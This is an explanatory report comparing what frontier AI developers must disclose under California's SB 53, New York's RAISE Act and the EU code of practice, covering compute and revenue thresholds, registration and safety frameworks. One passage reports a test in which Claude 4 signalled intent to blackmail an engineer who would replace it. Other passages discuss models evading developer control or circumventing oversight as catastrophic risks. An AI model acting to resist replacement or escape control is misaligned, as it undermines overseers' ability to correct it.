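# What frontier AI developers must disclose under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice

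## The three regimes and their legal force

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice set out what developers of the most capable AI models must disclose to the public or to a regulator about the dangers of their models. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code, published on 10 July 2025, describes how a developer can meet certain duties in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

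### Frontier models and the tests developers run

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad range of data that can serve many purposes, from answering questions to writing software. Frontier models are the most advanced foundation models. Progress has come mostly from using more computation in training, so the most advanced models at any time are generally those trained with the most computation, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. California and New York therefore define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU presumes "systemic risk" when training uses more than 10^25.

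Before release, developers try to find out whether a new model could do harm if misused or left unsupervised, for example by guiding an amateur towards a pathogen, breaking into a power grid's computers, or deceiving the people who monitor it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions three methods of testing. Benchmarks score the model on standard sets of tasks. In red teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave. Human uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. Developers usually publish the results in a system card or model card, a document released with the model.

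The Assembly committee told California's legislators about several experiments. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and the chatbots supplied detailed protocols for making them. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and in six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Anthropic's Claude 4 model signalled an intent to blackmail an engineer after researchers told it that he would soon replace it and was having an affair.

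Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. The MIT exercise, as the committee described it, did not measure how far the students would have got with a search engine. The drug-design system was a specialised tool and would fall outside both state laws. The blackmail took place in a test, and the committee acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about the danger from deceptive AI.

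Legislators chose disclosure mainly because most evidence of this kind comes from the developers' own testing. In SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Legislature acknowledged that the major developers already voluntarily published safety frameworks, which are written procedures for assessing and reducing severe risks. But it found that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. The committee added that model cards varied so much in depth that some models could look safer than others merely because of how their developers described them.

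### From the SB 1047 veto to the present rules

California's first attempt, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill SB 1047, was much stricter. It would have required safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and created a state board to oversee these rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that its requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and asked for rules based on evidence.

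Newsom then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency about risks and mitigations, as well as a system for reporting incidents. The Assembly committee quoted the report's comparison with the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The group argued that AI developers likewise know the most about their models' capabilities and risks, and that policy would improve if officials and outside experts could see that information. It also advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what existing technology, such as a search engine, already makes possible.

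SB 53, also Wiener's bill, adopted much of this advice, and late amendments narrowed it further. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for the stricter duties from $100 million to $500 million, and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential filings instead of public documents. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. His complaint about size applies to SB 53 too, since the law still covers only models above a computing threshold. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

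New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes, which lawmakers introduced as an amendment in January. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with a new one, whose core definitions match SB 53's almost word for word. Summaries of the RAISE Act from 2025 are therefore out of date. Illinois has followed with a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

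The EU began with a general law on AI, then worked out the details in a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter, the one that resembles the American laws, concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

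### Two statutes and a voluntary code

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are statutes, so they bind any company that meets their definitions, whether or not it has signed anything. Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release, and the Assembly committee called California's approach "very light-touch". However, a large frontier developer, meaning one above the $500 million revenue line, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Failure to do so is a violation under section 22757.15 in California and section 1427 in New York. The company therefore writes much of the rule that the state can enforce against it, which gives a cautious legal department some reason to promise little.

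The EU arrangement has two layers, and confusion between them is common. The AI Act is binding. Its Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model and covers documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models, which CSET summarises as follows:

- evaluate the model in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
- assess and mitigate those risks;
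- track and report serious incidents;
- keep the model secure against cyber and physical threats.

The Act leaves open what an adequate evaluation or mitigation looks like, and the code fills in that detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that sign can show compliance with the Act by adhering to it. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the code as an adequate tool for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty.

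It is unclear how much legal certainty the code gives signatories. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the code offered a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume a company following it complied with the Act. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in Objective A that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the Commission, could therefore in principle pursue a breach of Article 55 by a signatory that had carried out every measure in the code. The code's own wording should count for more than CSET's interpretation, though a signatory that can document its adherence will presumably start from a stronger position than a company with its own untested method.

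The code also sets a higher standard for the quality of developers' safety work than the state laws do. According to its recitals, appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to standards, thresholds and mitigations, but lets the developer decide their content.

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other adequate means. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the Commission's list. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55 and satisfy the AI Office by other means. CSET expected that, even for such a company, the code would indicate how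 much rigour officials would look for.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them against new models on 2 August 2026. In August 2027, it will gain the same power over models that existed before the duties applied.

### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

Both state laws revolve around one term. Section 22757.11 in California and section 1420 in New York define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

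- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The last item, evasion, can count as catastrophic-risk conduct without showing "materially increased catastrophic risk", although the thresholds for death, injury or damage still apply. Wiley's alert adds that qualifier, but the words come from the definition of a critical safety incident, a separate term that governs what developers must report after something goes wrong.

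The legislators excluded information that the public can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which puts the working group's idea of marginal risk into law. They also exempted lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under section 22757.16 in California and section 1423 in New York, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

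The EU term, systemic risk, is much wider and sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of financial damage. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines it as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the chain of companies and users that rely on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

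Samwald and colleagues singled out four systemic risks that every signatory of the EU code must examine for each model: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials; loss of control, meaning humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first three have rough counterparts in the state laws, though the wording on cyberattacks is narrower there.

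Harmful manipulation is on the EU code's list of risks but has no counterpart in the state laws. The code describes it as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and gives damage to democratic processes as an example. Only the EU list would cover a model that swayed an election through millions of personalised conversations. The state laws could still cover a model that ran a billion-dollar fraud on its own, because their list includes theft by false pretense.

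The difference on cyberattacks is less obvious and may matter more in practice. The state definition covers an attack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it does not appear to cover a criminal group directing a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, however great the damage. The EU definition does cover this case, because cyber offence includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the impact they can achieve.

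Signatories must also consider risks beyond the four named ones. Appendix 1.1 of the code gives examples, including public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. These do not count automatically, so a signatory has to decide whether its model gives rise to a risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65), which leaves considerable room for judgement.

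### Which authority does what

In California and New York, one office receives confidential filings and another goes to court. California's developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports to other state agencies but has no such clause for the summaries. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine who is covered.

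New York's RAISE Act is administered by an office in the Department of Financial Services, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). DIGIT opened a portal for registration and reports on 10 November 2026 (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). It can make rules and can itself penalise a large developer that fails to register. The state Attorney General handles other violations, and section 1422 requires DIGIT to consider forwarding incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Attorney General. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead this enforcement (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

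Signatories to the EU code give the AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks and, for each systemic-risk model, a detailed risk file called the Model Report. Under the California and New York laws, developers publish their frameworks and release reports on their own websites.

| Regime | Instrument | Date of effect | Receives filings | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Statute | 1 January 2026 | Cal OES | Attorney General |
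| New York, RAISE Act | Statute, in the text of the March 2026 amendment | 1 January 2027 | DFS office (DIGIT) | Attorney General; DFS office for registration failures |
| EU, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary code supporting binding duties in the AI Act | Code published 10 July 2025; duties apply from 2 August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones | AI Office | AI Office |

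## Which developers and models are covered

To work out whether a law covers it, a developer checks the computation used in training, its revenue, and whether the model has a link to the territory. It then registers with the authority or notifies it where the law requires this. California and New York use the same thresholds for computation and revenue. The EU sets a lower computation threshold and disregards revenue.

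### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of elementary calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers perform while training a model. California's law (section 22757.11) and New York's (section 1420) both set the threshold at 10^26 calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Both laws cover only foundation models, so a system that only forecasts the weather would not be covered, however much compute its developer used.

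The total must include the computation for the original training run and for any fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good attempts at tasks) or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A model can therefore cross the threshold months after its release. Each model appears to have its own total, so a developer that turns one base model into two products counts the base run toward both but has no reason to add the two products together.

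Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA and the RAISE Act text from the New York State Senate, a company can become a frontier developer just by starting to train a model with the intention of using that much computation, even if it releases nothing. Since companies budget for large training runs in advance, most should know their status on the first day.

The EU's two compute thresholds are both lower than the states'. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold.

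In California and New York, the compute threshold alone determines whether a model is covered. Officials cannot add a dangerous model that falls below it, and a developer cannot exempt a model above it by showing that the model is harmless. The EU threshold creates only a presumption, so the Commission can cover a model below it or exempt one above it.

### Revenue and smaller developers

California and New York both classify a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. For a small laboratory inside a large technology group, the whole group's revenue therefore counts. A minority investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer, and neither statute defines control by a percentage.

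Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up could raise billions, train one of the world's largest models and stay below the $500 million threshold while its sales were low. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027.

Under both laws, smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and refrain from materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must produce a safety framework, the fuller version of the transparency report and summaries of risks from internal use. New York's penalty clause, section 1427, also covers only large developers, which leaves little to enforce smaller developers' duties there.

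The AI Act has no revenue test for systemic-risk models, so a company that provides one has the same duties under Article 55 as Google, even if it has almost no revenue.

### Territorial links and exemptions

Section 1425 limits the RAISE Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so a chatbot that New Yorkers can open in a browser would very probably qualify. The National Law Review points out that coverage does not depend on where the company has its headquarters. Buying an ordinary AI application does not make a business a developer.

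New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium that the state runs with private partners. A New York university that trained a frontier model and sold access to it could not rely on the research exemption for the commercial activity. SB 53's definitions contain no academic exemption. They also contain no territorial test, so general principles of jurisdiction would have to determine how far the California law reaches.

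Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on that market.

### New York's disclosure statement

California has no register of developers. New York does: section 1428 forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. The statement must give:

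- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York State;
- its main owners;
- names and contact details for a first, second and third contact person, who will receive inquiries from the authorities.

The ownership rules are much stricter for private companies. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did so in the preceding five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent trades on a stock exchange, the list covers only owners of 50 percent or more, so a division of a listed company may have to name only its parent.

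Developers must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. A start-up that raises money often would presumably have to file again each time a new investor takes a 5 percent stake. A developer that does not file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The statute sets no fixed fee or cap. The Department of Financial Services divides the cost of administering the law pro rata among the large developers, but the statute does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else. The cost is likely to grow because the responsible office, DIGIT, is still hiring. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September 2026 and promised more, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

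DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The list will show which companies regard themselves as large frontier developers, but may not show which of their models passed the threshold, because none of the required items concerns a model or its training compute. DIGIT could ask for that information, since the statement must contain everything the office requires. It is also unclear whether the public will see the ownership details, because the statute does not make them confidential but only requires DIGIT to publish a list of developers.

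Press reports disagree about when registration became compulsory. After Hochul's announcement of 21 September, Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) put mandatory registration in November, but also gave 1 January 2027 as the date from which developers must register. Fingerlakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) reported only that the state would begin directing developers to register in November.

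Section 1428 takes effect with the rest of the article on 1 January 2027, so a developer could not have breached it in November. The National Law Review reports that the Department of Financial Services has directed large developers to register by 1 January. The registration portal opened on 10 November, giving them about seven weeks. Infobae reported that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that failed to register.

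### Notification and designation in the EU

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, after its model meets the 10^25 condition or the provider learns that it will. The duty will therefore often arise before training has finished.

When notifying the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as a systemic-risk model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, whereas New York's register lists companies.

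Models on the market before 2 August 2025 do not face enforcement until August 2027, and this later date may also cover newer work on them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's continuing work on its own model does not create a new model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. A company might therefore keep improving a model from early 2025 and still claim the later date, while a rival with a newly trained model of equal ability would already face enforcement.

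### Companies that modify another developer's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, such a company becomes a provider itself if the further training uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out how much computation the original training used, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and one-third of 10^23 for any other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

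It is less clear how firm the one-third threshold is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes crossing it as the specific case in which a modifier becomes a provider, and says this will be exceptional. But Orrick calls the threshold an "indicative criterion", and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case assessment of whether the change significantly affected the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that stays just below one-third can cite the FAQ, but might still be treated as a provider.

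A modifier that exceeds the threshold with an ordinary model has to document only its own changes, including the data it added. If the model is a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

The state laws have no one-third rule. They define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the threshold, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model appears not to be covered. There is some doubt, because a model's total includes the original training run, and the laws do not address cases where another company did that training.

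### Who has signed the EU code

According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a provider that signs the code signals its intention to adhere to it. A signature therefore does not show that the provider has carried out the measures. It also does not show that the provider has a systemic-risk model, because two of the code's chapters apply to providers without one.

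Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, including IBM and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. The Commission's current list is shorter:

| Position | Companies | How they show compliance with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | By adhering to the code |
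| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI | By adhering to the code on safety; by other adequate means on transparency and copyright |
| Refused to sign | Meta | By other adequate means throughout |

Meta has not signed the EU code of practice, but like signatories, it must notify the European Commission of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

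### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies have each trained a foundation model from scratch and offer it to customers in California, New York and the EU. The revenue figures are for the preceding calendar year and include affiliates.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8×10^25, plus 3×10^25 of reinforcement learning | $600 million | Large frontier developer | Systemic-risk model |
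| B | 2×10^26 | $90 million | Frontier developer, not large | Systemic-risk model |
| C | 4×10^25 | $3 billion | Not covered | Systemic-risk model |

Developer A's original run falls short of the state threshold. Reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.1×10^26 operations, and A's revenue then makes it a large frontier developer. It must publish a safety framework, file summaries of internal risks in both states, and register in New York. Neither state law would have applied if A had stopped at 1×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, for a total of 9×10^25. The additional training doesn't change whether A is covered in the EU, because A passed 10^25 early in its first run.

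Developer B used almost twice as much computation as A but has much lighter duties in the two states. It must publish a basic transparency report, without a summary of risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents. It does not need a safety framework or have to register in New York. If a company with $500 million in annual revenue bought a controlling stake in B, the affiliate rule would make B a large frontier developer even if its model did not change.

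Developer C is the richest of the three but has no duties under either state law. More than 6×10^25 further operations of fine-tuning would take its model over the 10^26 threshold. The EU treats C like the other two, so C must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties whether or not it signs the code.

The EU's threshold for modifiers also differs between these models, because it rises with the size of the original model. Another company would become the provider of A's model, and take on a provider's duties, if it used more than about 3.7×10^25 operations to modify it. For C's model, the threshold is about 1.3×10^25.

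### When outsiders cannot count the compute

All of this assumes that someone knows the number. The developer does, but many companies do not publish it, and outsiders then have to estimate. For a language model, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (adjustable numerical values) the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 3.6×10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but below the state one. If an outsider knew only that the developer used between 10 and 90 trillion tokens, the estimate for this model would range from 1.2×10^25 to 1.08×10^26. The company would be a frontier developer in both states at the upper end of that range, but in neither at the lower end.

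The computation used in reinforcement learning is harder to estimate, because the model generates many attempts that leave no visible trace in the finished product. The state definitions also do not mention computation used to produce artificial training data with another model, or in trial runs that the developer abandoned. A company close to the threshold could choose the reading that suits it. The National Law Review advises companies to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, but neither state law requires them to publish one.

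Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, disclose the number of parameters but often not the amount of training data. Neither California nor New York exempts these developers. Releasing weights counts as deployment because the definition includes making a model available for modification or copying. The EU exempts open-source providers from some documentation duties, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, but under Article 53 the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

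On paper, Chinese developers face the same tests as American ones. If a New York company downloaded a Chinese frontier model and ran it on a server in Manhattan, the model would be operating in the state, even if its developer had no office or customers there. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, would easily exceed the revenue threshold with its group's revenue included. An independent laboratory that publishes no accounts would be much harder to classify. The state laws give officials no procedure for checking a foreign company's training records. The EU is better placed because Annex XI of the AI Act includes training compute in the technical documentation that the AI Office can request, and the Commission can designate a model on other grounds.

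In its yearly review under section 22757.14, California's Department of Technology must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify, are simple to apply, and let a company determine its status before it begins training. The department must also consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and align its definitions with any federal definition consistent with the law's purposes.

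Developers can easily apply a compute threshold in advance, but others would have difficulty checking it. A test based on measured capabilities would track a model's danger more closely, and outsiders could repeat the measurements, but no company could be sure of the result before training.

The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would then have to enact. In New York, DIGIT can recommend updates to any part of the RAISE Act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold itself, without a new law, by adopting a delegated act under Article 51.

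## Writing and updating the safety framework

Many developers had written safety frameworks before any law required one. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy later that year, in September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these voluntary policies became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

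### Ten matters in a state framework

Section 22757.12(a) in California and section 1421(1) in New York list the same ten matters. They fall into four groups:

| Group | What the framework must address | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk; mitigations based on the results; a review of both before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company | (2), (3), (4) | (b), (c), (d) |
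| Security and incidents | Protecting the weights of unreleased models from tampering and theft; identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | (7), (8) | (g), (h) |
| Internal use | Catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including a model that circumvents oversight | (10) | (j) |
| Organisation | Standards and best practices; use of third parties; updates to the framework; internal governance | (1), (5), (6), (9) | (a), (e), (f), (i) |

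Under the rules on dangerous capabilities, the developer first describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen, and decides which test results would indicate that a model has it. If a model reaches this threshold, the developer applies safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens. Before releasing the model or using it extensively internally, the developer reviews whether the tests and safeguards are good enough.

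Under the item on updates, developers must describe how they decide that a model is "substantially modified" and so needs a new transparency report. A company that sets a high bar for substantial modification will publish fewer reports.

The two laws list the same ten matters, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company could arguably satisfy California with a general paragraph explaining that it weighs all relevant evidence before release. New York seems to require the company to explain who weighs the evidence, what they look at and what happens if they object. The RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, so no court has decided how much detail is enough. A company covered by both laws will probably publish a single framework, and would be wise to write it to meet New York's standard.

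Neither law requires developers to send their frameworks to a state office, but section 1429 in the New York State Senate text allows DIGIT to consider adding that requirement by regulation.

### Extra content under the EU code

Measure 1.1 of the EU code is more specific. Samwald and colleagues ask for a "state-of-the-art" framework that outlines the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk. It must also contain:

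- the points in a model's life at which the company will run lighter tests, such as automated ones, and the reasons for choosing those points;
- the criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, including tiers of risk, with a justification;
- an outline of the safeguards the company would need at each tier;
- estimates of when the company expects to have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far;
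- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to go ahead with a model;
- who is responsible for assessing and reducing the risks;
- how the company will update the framework.

Under Measure 4.1, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities, so the company has to consider the next danger in advance. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests may underestimate what a model can do and users may find ways around safeguards.

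The state laws don't require such forecasts. A signatory to the code can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. If a company expected that within nine months it would have its first model capable of attacking well-defended networks unaided, the AI Office could prepare for it and later check how accurate the forecast was.

The code requires a company to finish, or "confirm", its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Under Measure 1.4, the company must then give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days. If the company used all the time allowed, the AI Office would have only about a week to read the framework before release. Measure 1.4 does not require the company to wait for the office's opinion.

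Companies can start from a model framework that METR (2025) published for anyone to reuse. It is based mainly on the EU code and has sample wording and blank sections. METR cautioned that the template might not fully adhere to the code.

### Thresholds and safeguards left to the developer

Under all three regimes, the developer decides what level of capability makes a model too dangerous to release and what safeguards would make it safe enough.

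OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for California and the EU, shows how much these decisions matter. It sets three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Neither state law expressly forbids another company from waiting until the equivalent of Tier 3 to apply its strictest safeguards.

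The point of comparison matters too. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. If a company instead compared each model with its predecessor, each increase in help might look small, even if the increases together brought a novice close to making a weapon.

The EU code limits this freedom. A signatory must justify its criteria to the AI Office, and under Measure 4.2 it may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall it. The state laws contain no such ban, although a developer can write one into its own framework.

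The code comes closest to prescribing safeguards when it covers cybersecurity. Appendix 4 lists specific measures, but a signatory may substitute others that achieve the same objectives. The cybersecurity commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

### The duty to follow the framework

In California and New York, a large frontier developer that breaks a commitment in its own framework risks a civil penalty, even if nobody was harmed. SB 53's text, as AGORA reproduces it, provides a defence for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That defence applies only to the ban on false or misleading statements, so it does not excuse a developer that intended to follow its framework but failed.

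Vague wording lowers this risk. Suppose two developers have the same testing programme. Developer A's framework commits it to repeating its cyberattack tests every time training compute doubles, while Developer B's framework commits it to repeating them "where appropriate". Both skip one round because their testers are busy with another model. A has violated the law and B very probably has not, although the public faced the same danger in both cases.

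Real frameworks contain both firm and loose commitments. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full assessments, and that it "may solicit and obtain" advice from outside experts. OpenAI would find it hard to break either commitment, because "may" doesn't require it to do anything. Under the EU code, signatories "will" run the lighter tests at trigger points they choose. OpenAI describes its document as a public summary of its EU framework, so the full text that the AI Office sees may be firmer.

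A commitment can also sound strict but leave the decision to the company. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. But OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". To prove a breach, a prosecutor would probably need internal records showing that OpenAI itself had found the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway.

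Both states can penalise a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", so omitting any of the ten matters from the framework would be a violation. In New York, covering them in too little detail might also be a violation. That would be harder to establish in California, where the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each matter.

### The case for leaving the content to developers

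Anthropic has argued that developers should make their safety practices public, but that the law should not lock in technical methods that may become outdated. It praised SB 53 for giving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures, and asked for federal standards that can change as a consensus on best practices emerges.

Anthropic's own history supports the argument. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy contained precise rules, and in October 2024, after a year, Anthropic reported several small failures to meet them. It had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic said existing techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It judged that none of these failures had made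 its models materially more dangerous, then extended the testing interval from three months to six and made the policy more flexible (Anthropic, 2026).

If a legislature had written the sixfold margin into a statute, developers would have had to meet a requirement that nobody knew how to measure, perhaps for years. The example also shows a drawback of making precise commitments under the present laws. If SB 53 had applied to that policy in 2024, the three-day delay would have been a failure to comply with the company's own framework. Any penalty would presumably have been small, since it must reflect the severity of the violation, but a lawyer who read about the episode would still advise the next company to leave out the deadline.

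Flexible content therefore makes most sense for tests and safety margins that researchers do not yet know how to standardise. Developers have less reason to leave out who makes a decision or how often they test, since they can specify both without any scientific advance. New York's demand for detail may prove most useful on these points. Anthropic now wants Congress to go further than the states. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publish regular risk reports as well as a framework and system cards.

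### Separate documents for the law

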